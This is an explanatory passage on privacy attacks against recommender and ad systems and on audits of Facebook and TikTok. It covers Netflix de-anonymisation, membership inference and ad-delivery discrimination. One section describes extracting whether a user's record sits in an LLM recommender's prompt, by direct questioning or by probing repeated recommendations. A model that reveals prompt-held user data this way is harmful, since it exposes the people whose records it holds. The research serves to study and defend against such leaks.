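| Where the outsider looks | What the outsider already knows | What the outsider wants to learn |
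|---|---|---|
| Released data, such as a published file of ratings without names | A few of one person's films or purchases | The rest of that person's record |
| Visible recommendations, such as "related items" lists or the ads on someone's screen | Part of the person's history, or nothing but the ads | A hidden purchase, or a trait such as party preference |
| The model itself, through its answers to queries | The person's record, or most of it | Whether the company used that record to train or prompt the model |

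### Released data: the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its recommendations by 10%. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. The file contained films, ratings and dates, with numbers in place of subscribers' names. Netflix told subscribers that they probably couldn't find themselves in the file even if they knew all their own ratings, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the data.

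Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that a subscriber has rated, roughly what the ratings were and perhaps roughly when the subscriber gave them. A program then scores every record in the file:

score = (weight of film 1 × closeness for film 1) + (weight of film 2 × closeness for film 2) + …

Closeness is highest if the record has the same rating on the same date, and it shrinks as the ratings and dates move apart. The weight depends on how many subscribers rated the film:

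weight = 1 / log(number of raters)

Suppose a colleague has heard Ana talk about a blockbuster that 100,000 subscribers rated and a documentary that 50 rated. With natural logarithms, the blockbuster's weight is 1/11.5, or 0.09, and the documentary's is 1/3.9, or 0.26. A match on the documentary therefore counts about three times as much, rightly, because it narrows the search to 50 people, while a match on the blockbuster leaves 100,000.

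The highest score is not enough to identify Ana. Most subscribers were not in the file, and if Ana is one of them, the best match is a stranger. The program therefore checks how far the best record stands out from the runner-up:

gap = (best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

The program accepts the best-scoring record as a match only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations. With a best score of 0.9, a runner-up at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap is 4 standard deviations and the program reports a match. If the runner-up scores 0.8, the gap is only 1 and the program reports no match. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by deleting the target's record and running the program again. It usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

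| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 films, 2 of which may be wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

The last row's requirement is less demanding than it sounds, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500. Netflix's alterations to the data gave little protection. The researchers found two acquaintances in the file and compared the entries with their real accounts. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one of them, and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier alterations would have protected people better but made the data much less useful for the contest.

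These success rates come from a simulation, in which the researchers took the "known" films from the records themselves and added errors. They also tried the attack with real ratings that a few dozen people had posted publicly on the film website IMDb. Two of these people matched records in the Netflix file, with gaps of 28 and 15, while nearly everyone else had a gap of 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very hard to explain by chance. The sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

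One of the two matched records contained many ratings that the person had not posted on IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought they could infer the person's politics from strong opinions on "Fahrenheit 9/11" and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and make strong guesses about religion from the ratings of "Jesus of Nazareth" and "The Gospel of John". These inferences are much weaker than the match. An atheist who studies film may also have views on "The Gospel of John", and the researchers had no way to check their guesses.

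In December 2009 four Netflix users sued the company, alleging that the release broke the Video Privacy Protection Act, a US law on the privacy of video rentals. Netflix had already announced a second contest, for which it planned to release subscribers' ages, genders, postcodes and past film choices. It cancelled that contest in March 2010, citing the lawsuit and concerns from the Federal Trade Commission, and settled with the four users a week later. No court ruled on whether the first release was legal.

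Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, list later work that re-identified people in location records, credit card data and browsing histories, so the method's success did not depend on anything peculiar to films. A handful of ordinary facts can together identify a person, even if none of them is unique to that person. In principle, the answers to 33 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The Pillar picked out Jeffrey Burrill's phone in much the same way, using several familiar addresses. Narayanan and Shmatikov want companies to have to show that nobody can link their "anonymised" data to individuals, instead of leaving critics to prove that someone can. The Netflix case supports them, because outsiders could test the company's assurance only once the data were public and impossible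 to recall.

### Purchases inferred from "related items" lists

A company that never releases customer records may still publish lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought". *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that changes in these lists can reveal an individual customer's behaviour, even though each list combines the behaviour of many customers.

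Suppose Ana's colleague knows that Ana owns five obscure books on unrelated subjects. Probably nobody else owns all five. If a guide to living with bipolar disorder appears on the related-items lists of all five books on the same day, the most likely explanation is that Ana has just bought it. Obscure items are much more revealing than bestsellers, whose lists change for many reasons.

The colleague detects the trace of something Ana did, rather than predicting what she might buy from the behaviour of similar customers. The method works best if no other customer resembles her.

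| Where they tested it | Whose data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch, which based its advice on multiple-choice questions | 5 volunteers | A third of hidden answers inferred without error |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users | For one user, 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
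| Amazon | 539 active reviewers | Accuracy unknown; later reviews supported three example inferences |
| A simulated recommender using the Netflix data | 10,000 users | 4.5% of active users' ratings inferred at 90% accuracy |

The attacker in these tests starts with a lot of information: 200 of each reader's books on LibraryThing, each listener's 500 most-played tracks on Last.fm, and half of each user's history in the simulation. On Hunch, the attacker also has to get the target to answer particular questions. Amazon keeps purchases private, so the researchers could support an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. In one example, they inferred that a customer had bought a gay-themed film, and the customer reviewed it within a month. But that customer had already publicly reviewed many gay-themed books and films.

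Having many users also provides some protection. Calandrino and colleagues ran their simulation on 10,000 people because the full set of about 460,000 would have made accurate inferences difficult. With that many users and fewer than 18,000 films, dozens of people often rate the same pair of films on the same day, and their ratings mask the change one person causes. The attack is therefore most worrying on small sites, for rare items, and when the attacker knows the target's habits well, as an ex-partner might.

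The researchers also describe a more active attack on recommenders that look for similar users. An attacker creates fake accounts that copy what is known of the target's history. The system then treats the target as one of the fake accounts' closest neighbours and recommends the target's other items to those accounts.

### Traits inferred from the ads on someone's screen

Facebook users see different ads, partly because advertisers choose their audiences and partly because Facebook's ad delivery favours some groups over others. The ads a person sees therefore contain information about that person. Chen and colleagues tested how much a stranger could learn from the ads alone.

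One study used 435,314 ad impressions from 891 Australian Facebook users who volunteered to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw between 2021 and 2023. The imagined attacker runs a seemingly harmless extension, such as a coupon finder, that already has permission to read web pages. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each ad and summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user. It then guessed six traits from all of a user's summaries, without any training on people whose traits were known.

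The researchers compared its guesses with guesses based on Australian population statistics. In a separate test, six people and six language models guessed the same traits from 100 single sessions of about seven ads each. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| Trait | Model, all sessions | Better population-based guess | Volunteers' commonest answer | Human average, one session | Best model, one session |
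|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75 | 50 | 64 | 74 | 76 |
| Age (7 groups) | 41 | 21 | 21 | 22 | 36 |
| Income (12 groups) | 9 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Education | 45 | 27 | 42 | 34 | 51 |
| Employment | 62 | 57 | 57 | 38 | 53 |
| Party preference | 40 | 20 | 37 | 25 | 32 |

The fourth column, calculated from the make-up of the sample, shows the score for giving every volunteer the group's most common answer. The model's results look much less impressive against this baseline. The volunteers were far from typical Australians, with 37% preferring Labor, 35% the Greens and only 3% the conservative Coalition, so population-based guesses did badly on party preference and the model beat them easily. But answering "Labor" for everyone would have scored within three points of the model.

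The ads carried some political signal. The model's macro F1, a score that gives every party equal weight, was 24%, compared with 11% for always guessing "Labor". The result for age is more convincing, because the model was right about twice as often as either baseline and its average error was less than one age group. It could not predict income.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models match or exceed human judgement. That holds for most traits, but the last column shows whichever of the six models did best on each trait, and the human average beat four of the six on gender. Both people and models would probably have done better on party preference by answering "Labor" every time. The models' main advantage is their low price, with Gemini processing a session for about a fifth of a cent.

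Party preference is the only one of the six traits that clearly falls under Article 9 of the GDPR. The experiment did not test health, religion, sexual orientation or ethnicity. Nobody has measured whether ads reveal a serious illness better than they reveal a vote, but they might, since few healthy people see repeated ads like those for "natural" cancer cures on Chris McQueen's phone.

### Traits inferred from recommendation lists

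Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer users' traits from their recommendations, which someone else might see in a screenshot, for example. They trained a recommender on public datasets and used its top 20 suggestions. They compared attackers with different levels of access, from a curious user who sees only the lists to a researcher who also has other people's viewing histories. Every attacker could learn from users whose traits were already known.

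These are their best results for MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings from about 6,000 people:

| Trait | Lists only | Lists and other users' histories | Commonest answer in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71% | 76% | 72% |
| Age (7 groups) | 35% | 47% | 35% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 21% | 13% |

Zhang and Liu do not report the figures in the last column, which follow from the dataset's published make-up. They show that the curious user, the most realistic of these attackers, did no better than someone who gave the same answer for everyone. The better results required the histories of up to 90% of the other users, which a person looking at a screenshot would not have. The experiment did not cover health or religion.

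### Membership inference

The third kind of attack targets the model. In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's record tries to work out whether the model was trained on it. The answer usually reveals little about a film service's user, but it would reveal a diagnosis if the recommender was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research and distinguishes attacks on whole users, single interactions and social ties. An attack on a single interaction might test whether the training data include Ana's purchase of blood-sugar test strips. A "yes" would show that she bought them, so these attacks can expose more than attacks on whole users, but they are harder.

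The attacks rely on small differences between a model's output for data it was trained on and its output for other data. In one of the simpler versions, the attacker compares a person's recommendations with that person's past choices and with the popular items that the service shows to accounts with no history. If the recommendations are closer to the past choices, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

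That conclusion is often unreliable. As He and colleagues point out, many current systems can personalise recommendations for people who were not in the training data. Two people with similar tastes may also get similar recommendations even if the company trained on only one person's data. Lists of ten items or fewer, which are all that many services show at a time, often give too weak a signal.

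### New places to leak in language-model recommenders

Some newer recommenders use a language model to choose items. One way to build them is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on user histories written out as text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, attacked several such models. The usual method relies on a shadow model, an imitation of the target that the attacker trains in order to study how it treats data it has and has not seen. Li and colleagues instead trained their imitation to exaggerate that difference. These are the AUCs for T5, a fairly small language model:

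| Dataset | New attack | Shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (music) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Delicious (web bookmarks) | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The film and book results are strong, but this attacker has unusual advantages. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker already holds 5% of the fine-tuning records. The method also uses the probabilities that the target model assigns to possible words, but a shopping site would normally show only the resulting recommendations.

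A language model can also receive user data after training, through its prompt. A conventional recommender encodes Ana's history in millions of numbers, but a prompt can contain it as readable text. Some systems retrieve a few past users from a database and put their histories and recommendations into the prompt as examples to follow. If Ana is one of those users, her viewing could help produce Ben's recommendations, and Ben's questions to the system might reveal something about her.

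He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested this on six freely available models with film, book and beauty-product data. Their attacker knows Ana's history and the recommendations she once received, and wants to know whether her record is in the prompt. They tried four approaches:

- Measuring how closely the recommendations resembled Ana's history, as in attacks on conventional recommenders, gave poor results.
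- Asking the model directly whether it had seen a user with this history worked surprisingly well, until the researchers added an instruction not to answer such questions.
- Requesting recommendations for Ana's history worked because the model tended to repeat her old ones if they were in the prompt. The best cut-off for declaring a match was usually between 6 and 10 repeated items.
- Replacing part of the history with unrelated items worked because the model tended to stick to its earlier recommendations if it had seen Ana's record.

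The last two approaches were among the most effective. Both remained effective in most tests with between one and ten examples in the prompt. Two of the newer models, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS, seemed more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers also checked whether the models might have memorised the public film data during training. The three models they report could complete the histories of only 0.03% to 0.22% of users, so the leaks almost certainly came from the prompts.

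The immediate harm is limited, because this attacker must already know Ana's history and learns only that the system is using it. The leak could be more serious in a live system, which may choose examples from users who resemble the current one, whereas the researchers chose them at random. If someone submitted Ana's history, such a system would probably retrieve her record if it had one. The attack would then reveal whether she is a customer, which would be sensitive for an addiction-treatment app.

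An assistant's memory feature could also leak sensitive data. The assistant keeps notes about a user, such as "recently diagnosed with epilepsy", and adds them to later prompts. Someone who borrows the user's phone might then learn about the diagnosis from the recommendations, without seeing the original conversation. This risk is plausible, but neither of these experiments tested it.

### From public datasets to live systems

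Most of the recent attacks targeted recommenders that the researchers had built themselves from a few public datasets. MovieLens-1M has about 6,000 users, and the music dataset that Zhang and Liu used has 844. YouTube and Amazon have far more users, whose behaviour helps to hide any one person's effect on a shared list or model. But both services also keep longer and more detailed histories, and the Netflix experiment suggests that a longer history makes a person easier to recognise if it becomes public. Small experiments may therefore overstate the risk from public lists and understate the risk from released data.

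The tests also tend to make membership inference look more reliable than it would be in practice. Half of the people tested in the prompt experiment were members, but members may be rare among the people a real attacker would check. If so, most of the people the attack flags would not be members.

Access to the model itself is rarer still. According to He and colleagues' survey, outsiders almost never see a live recommender's internal numbers, and developers use attacks that require those numbers mostly to find out which of their own users are most exposed.

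Companies that want to combine data about people seldom need any of these techniques. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed in 2019 that the market for linking different companies' records mostly relies on scrambled email addresses and phone numbers, which the companies describe as anonymous. Companies can match these codes in the same way that Meta matches a patient's scrambled email address to a Facebook account.

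## Audits of live platforms: sensitive labels, feeds and unequal advertising

Auditors test live services such as Facebook and TikTok, which have real videos, real advertisers and far more users than the recommenders in most attack experiments. Auditors can show what a platform does, but they usually have to infer why.

### Three ways to audit a platform

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as how long they watch sad videos, and compare their feeds. If they run enough accounts to rule out chance, they can attribute differences in the feeds to that difference in behaviour. But a bot with no history and a fixed script does not behave much like a person.

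Other auditors collect data from real users, who install a browser extension or hand over the files a platform holds on them. These data show what happens to people with years of history on a service. But someone who sees ads for insulin pens differs from other users in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference led to the ads. Volunteers may also be unusual, like the Australian Facebook users, only 3% of whom preferred the Coalition.

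Researchers can also buy test advertisements. They give several ads the same audience, budget and schedule, then use the platform's reports to compare who saw each one. Because the advertiser's settings are identical, any consistent difference must come from how the platform and its auction treat the content of the ads. The reports give only totals for groups and cover only the researchers' own ads.

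Platforms' own explanations of their recommendations cannot replace audits. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that up to 40% of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos were wrong. TikTok told one artificial account that the account had commented on similar videos, but it had never commented on anything.

### Sensitive labels on Facebook

One of the three researchers behind *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018) received a Facebook ad for renting rooms within "the gay community". Facebook let users see the interests it had assigned to them, and this researcher's list included "Homosexuality", although the researcher had never stated a sexual orientation on Facebook. The team then measured how common such labels were:

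1. They collected 126,192 different labels that Facebook had assigned to 4,577 people who used the team's browser extension.
2. A program compared the labels with words about politics, religion, health, ethnicity and sexuality, and cut the list to 4,452.
3. Twelve researchers sorted these by hand, with five votes on each label. A majority classed 2,092 as sensitive.
4. The team entered the 500 most common sensitive labels into Facebook's tool for advertisers, which estimates how many people an ad could reach.

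The tool showed that 73% of Facebook's users in the EU, or 40% of the EU's population, had at least one of these labels. The fourth step makes the audit strong because the estimate covers all of Facebook's users, not just the volunteers. Among the volunteers, 81% of sensitive labels came from liking a page, 16% from clicking an ad and only 0.03% from the user adding them.

The 73% is a broad measure, since 58% of the sensitive labels concerned politics, and liking a politician's page is not very private. The follow-up by Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues (2019), *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, included a stricter test using 15 labels that an expert from Spain's data protection regulator had checked against the GDPR.

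| Label | Facebook users in Europe | Facebook users in 197 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| Veganism | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| Bible | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Homosexuality | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Oncology | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Any of the 15 | 38.3% | 33.5% |

Even the strict list includes veganism, which many people would freely disclose, but some of the other labels could get people killed. Facebook had assigned the label "Homosexuality" to 540,000 users in Saudi Arabia, where the punishment for gay sex can be death. In November 2020 the number was still 250,000, according to a later article by González Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues.

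An attacker could have identified some of these people without access to Facebook's records, by targeting an ad at the label and tricking those who clicked into giving their names. The estimated cost was between €0.015 and €1.50 per person.

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, made little difference at first. Facebook removed a few labels, including "Islam", "Christianity" and "Communism", but by February 2019 the share of EU users with a sensitive label had fallen by only about one percentage point.

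When The Guardian reported on the labels in May 2018, Facebook replied that classifying users' interests was different from classifying their personal traits, according to The News Minute's *Facebook allows advertisers to target sensitive user interests*. Facebook later told The Markup that interest categories come from people's activity on Facebook, not their medical history.

Facebook is right that an interest is weak evidence of a trait. It had assigned the interest "Homosexuality" to 12% of users in Afghanistan, about three times the share of men labelled gay in Kosinski and colleagues' American sample. But if a relative or the police conclude from the label that an Afghan user is gay, that user is in danger whether or not the label is correct.

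Facebook's advertising rules also undercut its reply. They banned ads with the wording "Are you gay?" or "Do you have diabetes?", but allowed "Gay dating online now" and "New diabetes treatment available". Advertisers could therefore aim an ad at people whom Facebook associated with diabetes, as long as the wording did not reveal that association. Target similarly hid its pregnancy predictions by placing ads for lawn mowers next to ads for nappies.

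### What Meta removed in 2022, and what remained

In January 2022 Meta began removing labels for topics that "people may perceive as sensitive". Its announcement, *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021), gave examples such as "Chemotherapy", "LGBT culture", "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays". Most existing campaigns could keep using the old labels until March 17.

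For *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (Waller and Lecher, 2022), reporters at The Markup compared the options before and after the change. They also used data from a panel of Facebook users to see which labels advertisers were using.

| Removed | Still available | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| BET (Black Entertainment Television) | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% overlap between the audiences |
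| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | More than 13 million users in common |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | Medtronic used it to advertise an insulin pen |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Piro | 86% of Piro's audience also had the Fox label |

After the reporters asked about several of these substitutes, Meta removed them too and reasonably described the removal as an ongoing process. But removing one label protects almost nobody if another reaches 99% of the same people, so a company that deletes labels one at a time will always have more substitutes to remove.

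The change also hindered some well-meaning advertisers. SMASH Labs, which recruits gay and bisexual men for medical research, switched its ad targeting from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race". Its recruitment consultant, Daniel Carr, said the change had complicated the work without achieving anything.

A later panel study, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), found that advertisers had used 6,028 different interests, including "Fibromyalgia awareness", "Gay Love" and "Judaism", to reach its participants. Some of these ads may have run before the old labels stopped working, so the list is weaker evidence of which labels remained available than The Markup's comparison.

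European law now bans platforms from targeting ads by using special category data to profile people, and it requires large platforms to hire outside auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews their audits. At YouTube, the auditors relied on a list of permitted targeting options that contains no sensitive categories. At Meta, they noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data in their own campaigns. Neither check would detect a proxy for diabetes such as "Sugar substitute", or a delivery algorithm that learns on its own who clicks on ads for insulin pens.

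### TikTok's response to signs of distress

Video feeds can work without such labels. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, responds when a new user shows signs of distress.

The researchers ran 30 new accounts from January 1 to 7, 2026. On the first day, half of them searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the resulting videos and then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. A language model judged from screenshots and captions whether each video concerned mental health, and the accounts followed one of three scripts:

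- Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped others after about 7.
- Avoidant accounts did the reverse.
- Passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds.

With two kinds of search and three scripts, there were six conditions of five accounts each. No account liked or followed anything. Across 8,727 videos, these were the shares that the model marked as mental-health content:

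| Script | After a search expressing distress | After a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% | 45% |
| Passive | 20% | 16% |
| Avoidant | 13% | 11% |

Watching videos affected the feed far more than the wording of the search did. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos and fewer potentially harmful ones, but they still saw some harmful videos, including ones about suicide and self-harm. The largest harmful categories were unfounded self-diagnosis and "good vibes only" messages that dismiss real distress, both milder than the suicide and self-harm videos.

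The model's mistakes affect the low figures most. In a check of 100 videos against one person's judgement, it identified every mental-health video, but only 63% of the videos it marked were about mental health. That fits 12 correct labels out of 19, with 7 of the 88 unrelated videos mislabelled. If it mislabelled unrelated videos at that rate in every feed, the true share of mental-health videos would be about 41% for engaged accounts but only 3% to 5% for avoidant ones. Skipping such videos may therefore work better than the audit suggests.

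The researchers interpret the videos that remained as a lasting effect of one day's searches. But they had no comparison accounts that never searched, so TikTok may show some of those videos to everyone. The figures for harmful content are even less reliable. One figure is 18% to 27% of everything the engaged accounts saw, and another is about 42% of their recommended videos. Both can't be right, because about 40 of the 42 videos in an average session were recommendations.

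The main result has some independent support. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learned by trial and error which actions made TikTok show more of a chosen topic. It received twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account.

### How a feed can act on illness without a diagnosis

Suppose the invented video service adds three videos: "Why I feel hopeless" at (−0.5, −0.8), "My panic attacks" at (−0.6, −0.7) and "How I got better" at (−0.4, −0.8). They lie close together because many of the same people watch them. A new user, Eli, has an embedding that starts at (0, 0). Eli watches the first video to the end, and training moves the embedding to (−0.25, −0.40).

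Eli's score is now 0.43 for the panic attacks, 0.42 for the recovery story and −0.36 for the football highlights. The service has stored a watch time and two numbers, and no field contains the word "depressed". The scores would be the same if Eli were a psychology student.

The example also suggests why asking for help did so little to protect the TikTok accounts. Videos about despair and recovery attract many of the same viewers, so a system that learns from viewing will place them close together. The researchers offer a similar explanation but could not inspect TikTok's model to confirm it. A rule limiting how many such videos appear in a row would change Eli's feed, but a ban on storing diagnoses would not.

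### Would the same audit give the same result next year?

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits of what shapes TikTok's feed. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and another's had disappeared. TikTok banned five of their bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

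Earlier audits had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. In an earlier audit, the feeds of accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar on average, measured by shared hashtags, compared with about 10% in the new one. Using a different measure of similarity could also change the conclusion.

TikTok may have changed, but some of the difference probably came from the method. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data files, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok may have ignored those actions because the bots used its website rather than its app.

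This is partly reassuring for the mental-health audit, which relied only on watch time. But with five accounts in each condition and so much variation between identical accounts, its smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also withheld their scripts and data to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but makes the audit harder to repeat. The gap between 45% and 11% is probably real, but the exact percentages describe only one week in January 2026.

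### Unequal treatment for an assumed interest

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US newsroom, bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook renamed the label "multicultural affinity" and agreed to bar advertisers from using it in ads for housing, jobs or financial services.

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter calls this kind of practice affinity profiling, in which companies group people by assumed interests rather than known traits and treat the groups differently. If a landlord hides an ad from everyone labelled as interested in "Jewish holidays", both a Jewish tenant and a Catholic baker who once looked up challah recipes could miss the flat. Wachter argues that the law should protect both of them under the concept of discrimination by association. Neither would then have to reveal their religion to complain.

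This is a good answer to Facebook's point that interests are not traits, because the baker loses the flat even though the assumption was wrong. Deciding which interests count is difficult. "Jewish holidays" plainly stands in for a protected group, but "Contemporary R&B", which Starbucks used to advertise a pistachio latte, is a looser proxy, and that ad did not affect anyone's housing.

### How advertising skews without anyone choosing it

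An ad can miss a whole group even if the advertiser excludes nobody. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to choose between competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

In a hypothetical example, a sawmill bids £2 per click for a job ad on Facebook. Facebook predicts a 2% chance that Ben will click and a 1% chance that Ana will. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 4p for Ben and 2p for Ana. If a shoe ad is worth 3p for each of them, Ben sees the job ad and Ana sees the shoe ad. A small difference in the predictions therefore decides whether someone sees the job ad at all, and if the predictions differ by sex, hardly any women will see it.

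Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. Ads with identical targeting reached very different people:

| Advertised job | Audience in the most extreme cases |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Budget also affected who saw an ad. The same ad's audience was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

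In one experiment, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw only a blank white square, but Facebook still delivered the two sets of ads differently. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. The researchers caution that their results describe their own ads and not job ads in general. Skewed ad delivery also lets an outsider guess a person's traits from the ads they see.

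### The housing settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, religion, sex, disability and other characteristics, partly through its delivery algorithms. The two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). The sum was trivial for Meta. More importantly, the company agreed to change how it delivers housing ads, under court oversight until June 27, 2026. It later extended the new system to job and credit ads.

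The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. For sex, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If men make up half of an ad's eligible audience but receive 40% of its views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. For the same eligible audience, a sawmill ad with 90% of its views going to men would have a variance of 40%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%. When the mix of people seeing an ad moves away from the mix in its eligible audience, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users.

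Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, with the system active for only one of each pair. It did reduce the variance. But it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

- The measure counts views, so Meta could improve it by showing an ad again to women who had already seen it.
- If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta could balance it by dropping 200 men, which helps no woman.
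- An ad with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet its targets mostly with small advertisers.

The terms permit these practices, but the experiments do not show that Meta did all of them. A simpler method of splitting the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group for less money, so the higher cost was avoidable.

Unequal delivery extends beyond housing ads and beyond differences by sex and race. Sabri and colleagues ran 56 TikTok accounts in March and April 2026 and found some evidence that the most expensive phones received fewer ads and the cheapest phones received more discounts. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so the audit cannot separate advertisers' choices from TikTok's.

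### Measuring discrimination requires sensitive data

To check whether Black users see fewer housing ads, someone has to know or estimate which users are Black. Facebook gives advertisers no racial breakdown of who saw an ad, so Ali and colleagues had to develop their own way to estimate it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postcode. Someone with that surname and postcode then has a 75% chance of being Black.

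Such estimates can be wrong about individuals and still be useful for totals. But they are also inferences about a sensitive trait, of the kind that privacy campaigners want companies to stop making. Meta limits the privacy risk by adding random noise to its measurements and keeping individual users' race out of the part of the system that adjusts bids. The noise makes Meta's figures harder to verify for the settlement's outside reviewer, who already depends on totals that Meta supplies.

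Collecting less data can therefore hide discrimination without ending it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the related problem of correcting skewed delivery when demographic data are missing. Meta's removal of sensitive labels had a similar side effect. González Cabañas and colleagues could count the users labelled "Homosexuality" only because Facebook offered that label to advertisers. Once a platform deletes such a label, outsiders can no longer count the people it covered, even if the platform's embeddings still contain the same pattern.

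## What users know and accept: surveys and choice experiments

Facebook users could read their list of interest labels on the "Your ad preferences" page, but few had done so. In September and October 2018, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 963 US adults with Facebook accounts to look at their lists (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*).

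Of these users, 88% found that Facebook had assigned them categories, and 74% had not known its list of categories existed. While 59% said the list described them at least somewhat accurately, 27% said it did not. About half (51%) were uncomfortable that Facebook had made the list.

In another Pew survey that year, 65% of US social media users thought a platform could easily work out their religious beliefs, and 71% said the same of their politics. Yet most Facebook users did not know that the company had already made some inferences of this kind about them and would show them the results.

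### What people know now

Recent surveys find a similar gap. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveys adults aged 16 and over every year. In the 2026 results, 89% know that companies collect their data but only 31% can identify how, according to a summary by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers. In a 2023 US survey reported by 9to5Mac (2023), 67% of adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, up from 59% in an earlier survey. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure.

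Some people who don't know how ads are targeted guess. In interviews for Ofcom's *Adults' media lives 2025* (2025), participants suspected that their devices were listening to conversations to target ads. Tracking pixels and location records could explain many of the ads that prompt this suspicion, but they are harder to picture than a microphone.

People also find it hard to guess what their own data reveal. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 Americans judged which personal details an AI model could infer from short texts, and did little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to block an inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time. Viewing histories would probably be even harder to judge. Dev, the invented user who watched one cooking video, could not have known that churchgoers watched it too.

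### Reactions to seeing the inferences

Asking people about "inferred data" in the abstract is not very informative if they don't know what a company can infer, so several teams have shown participants actual inferences about themselves.

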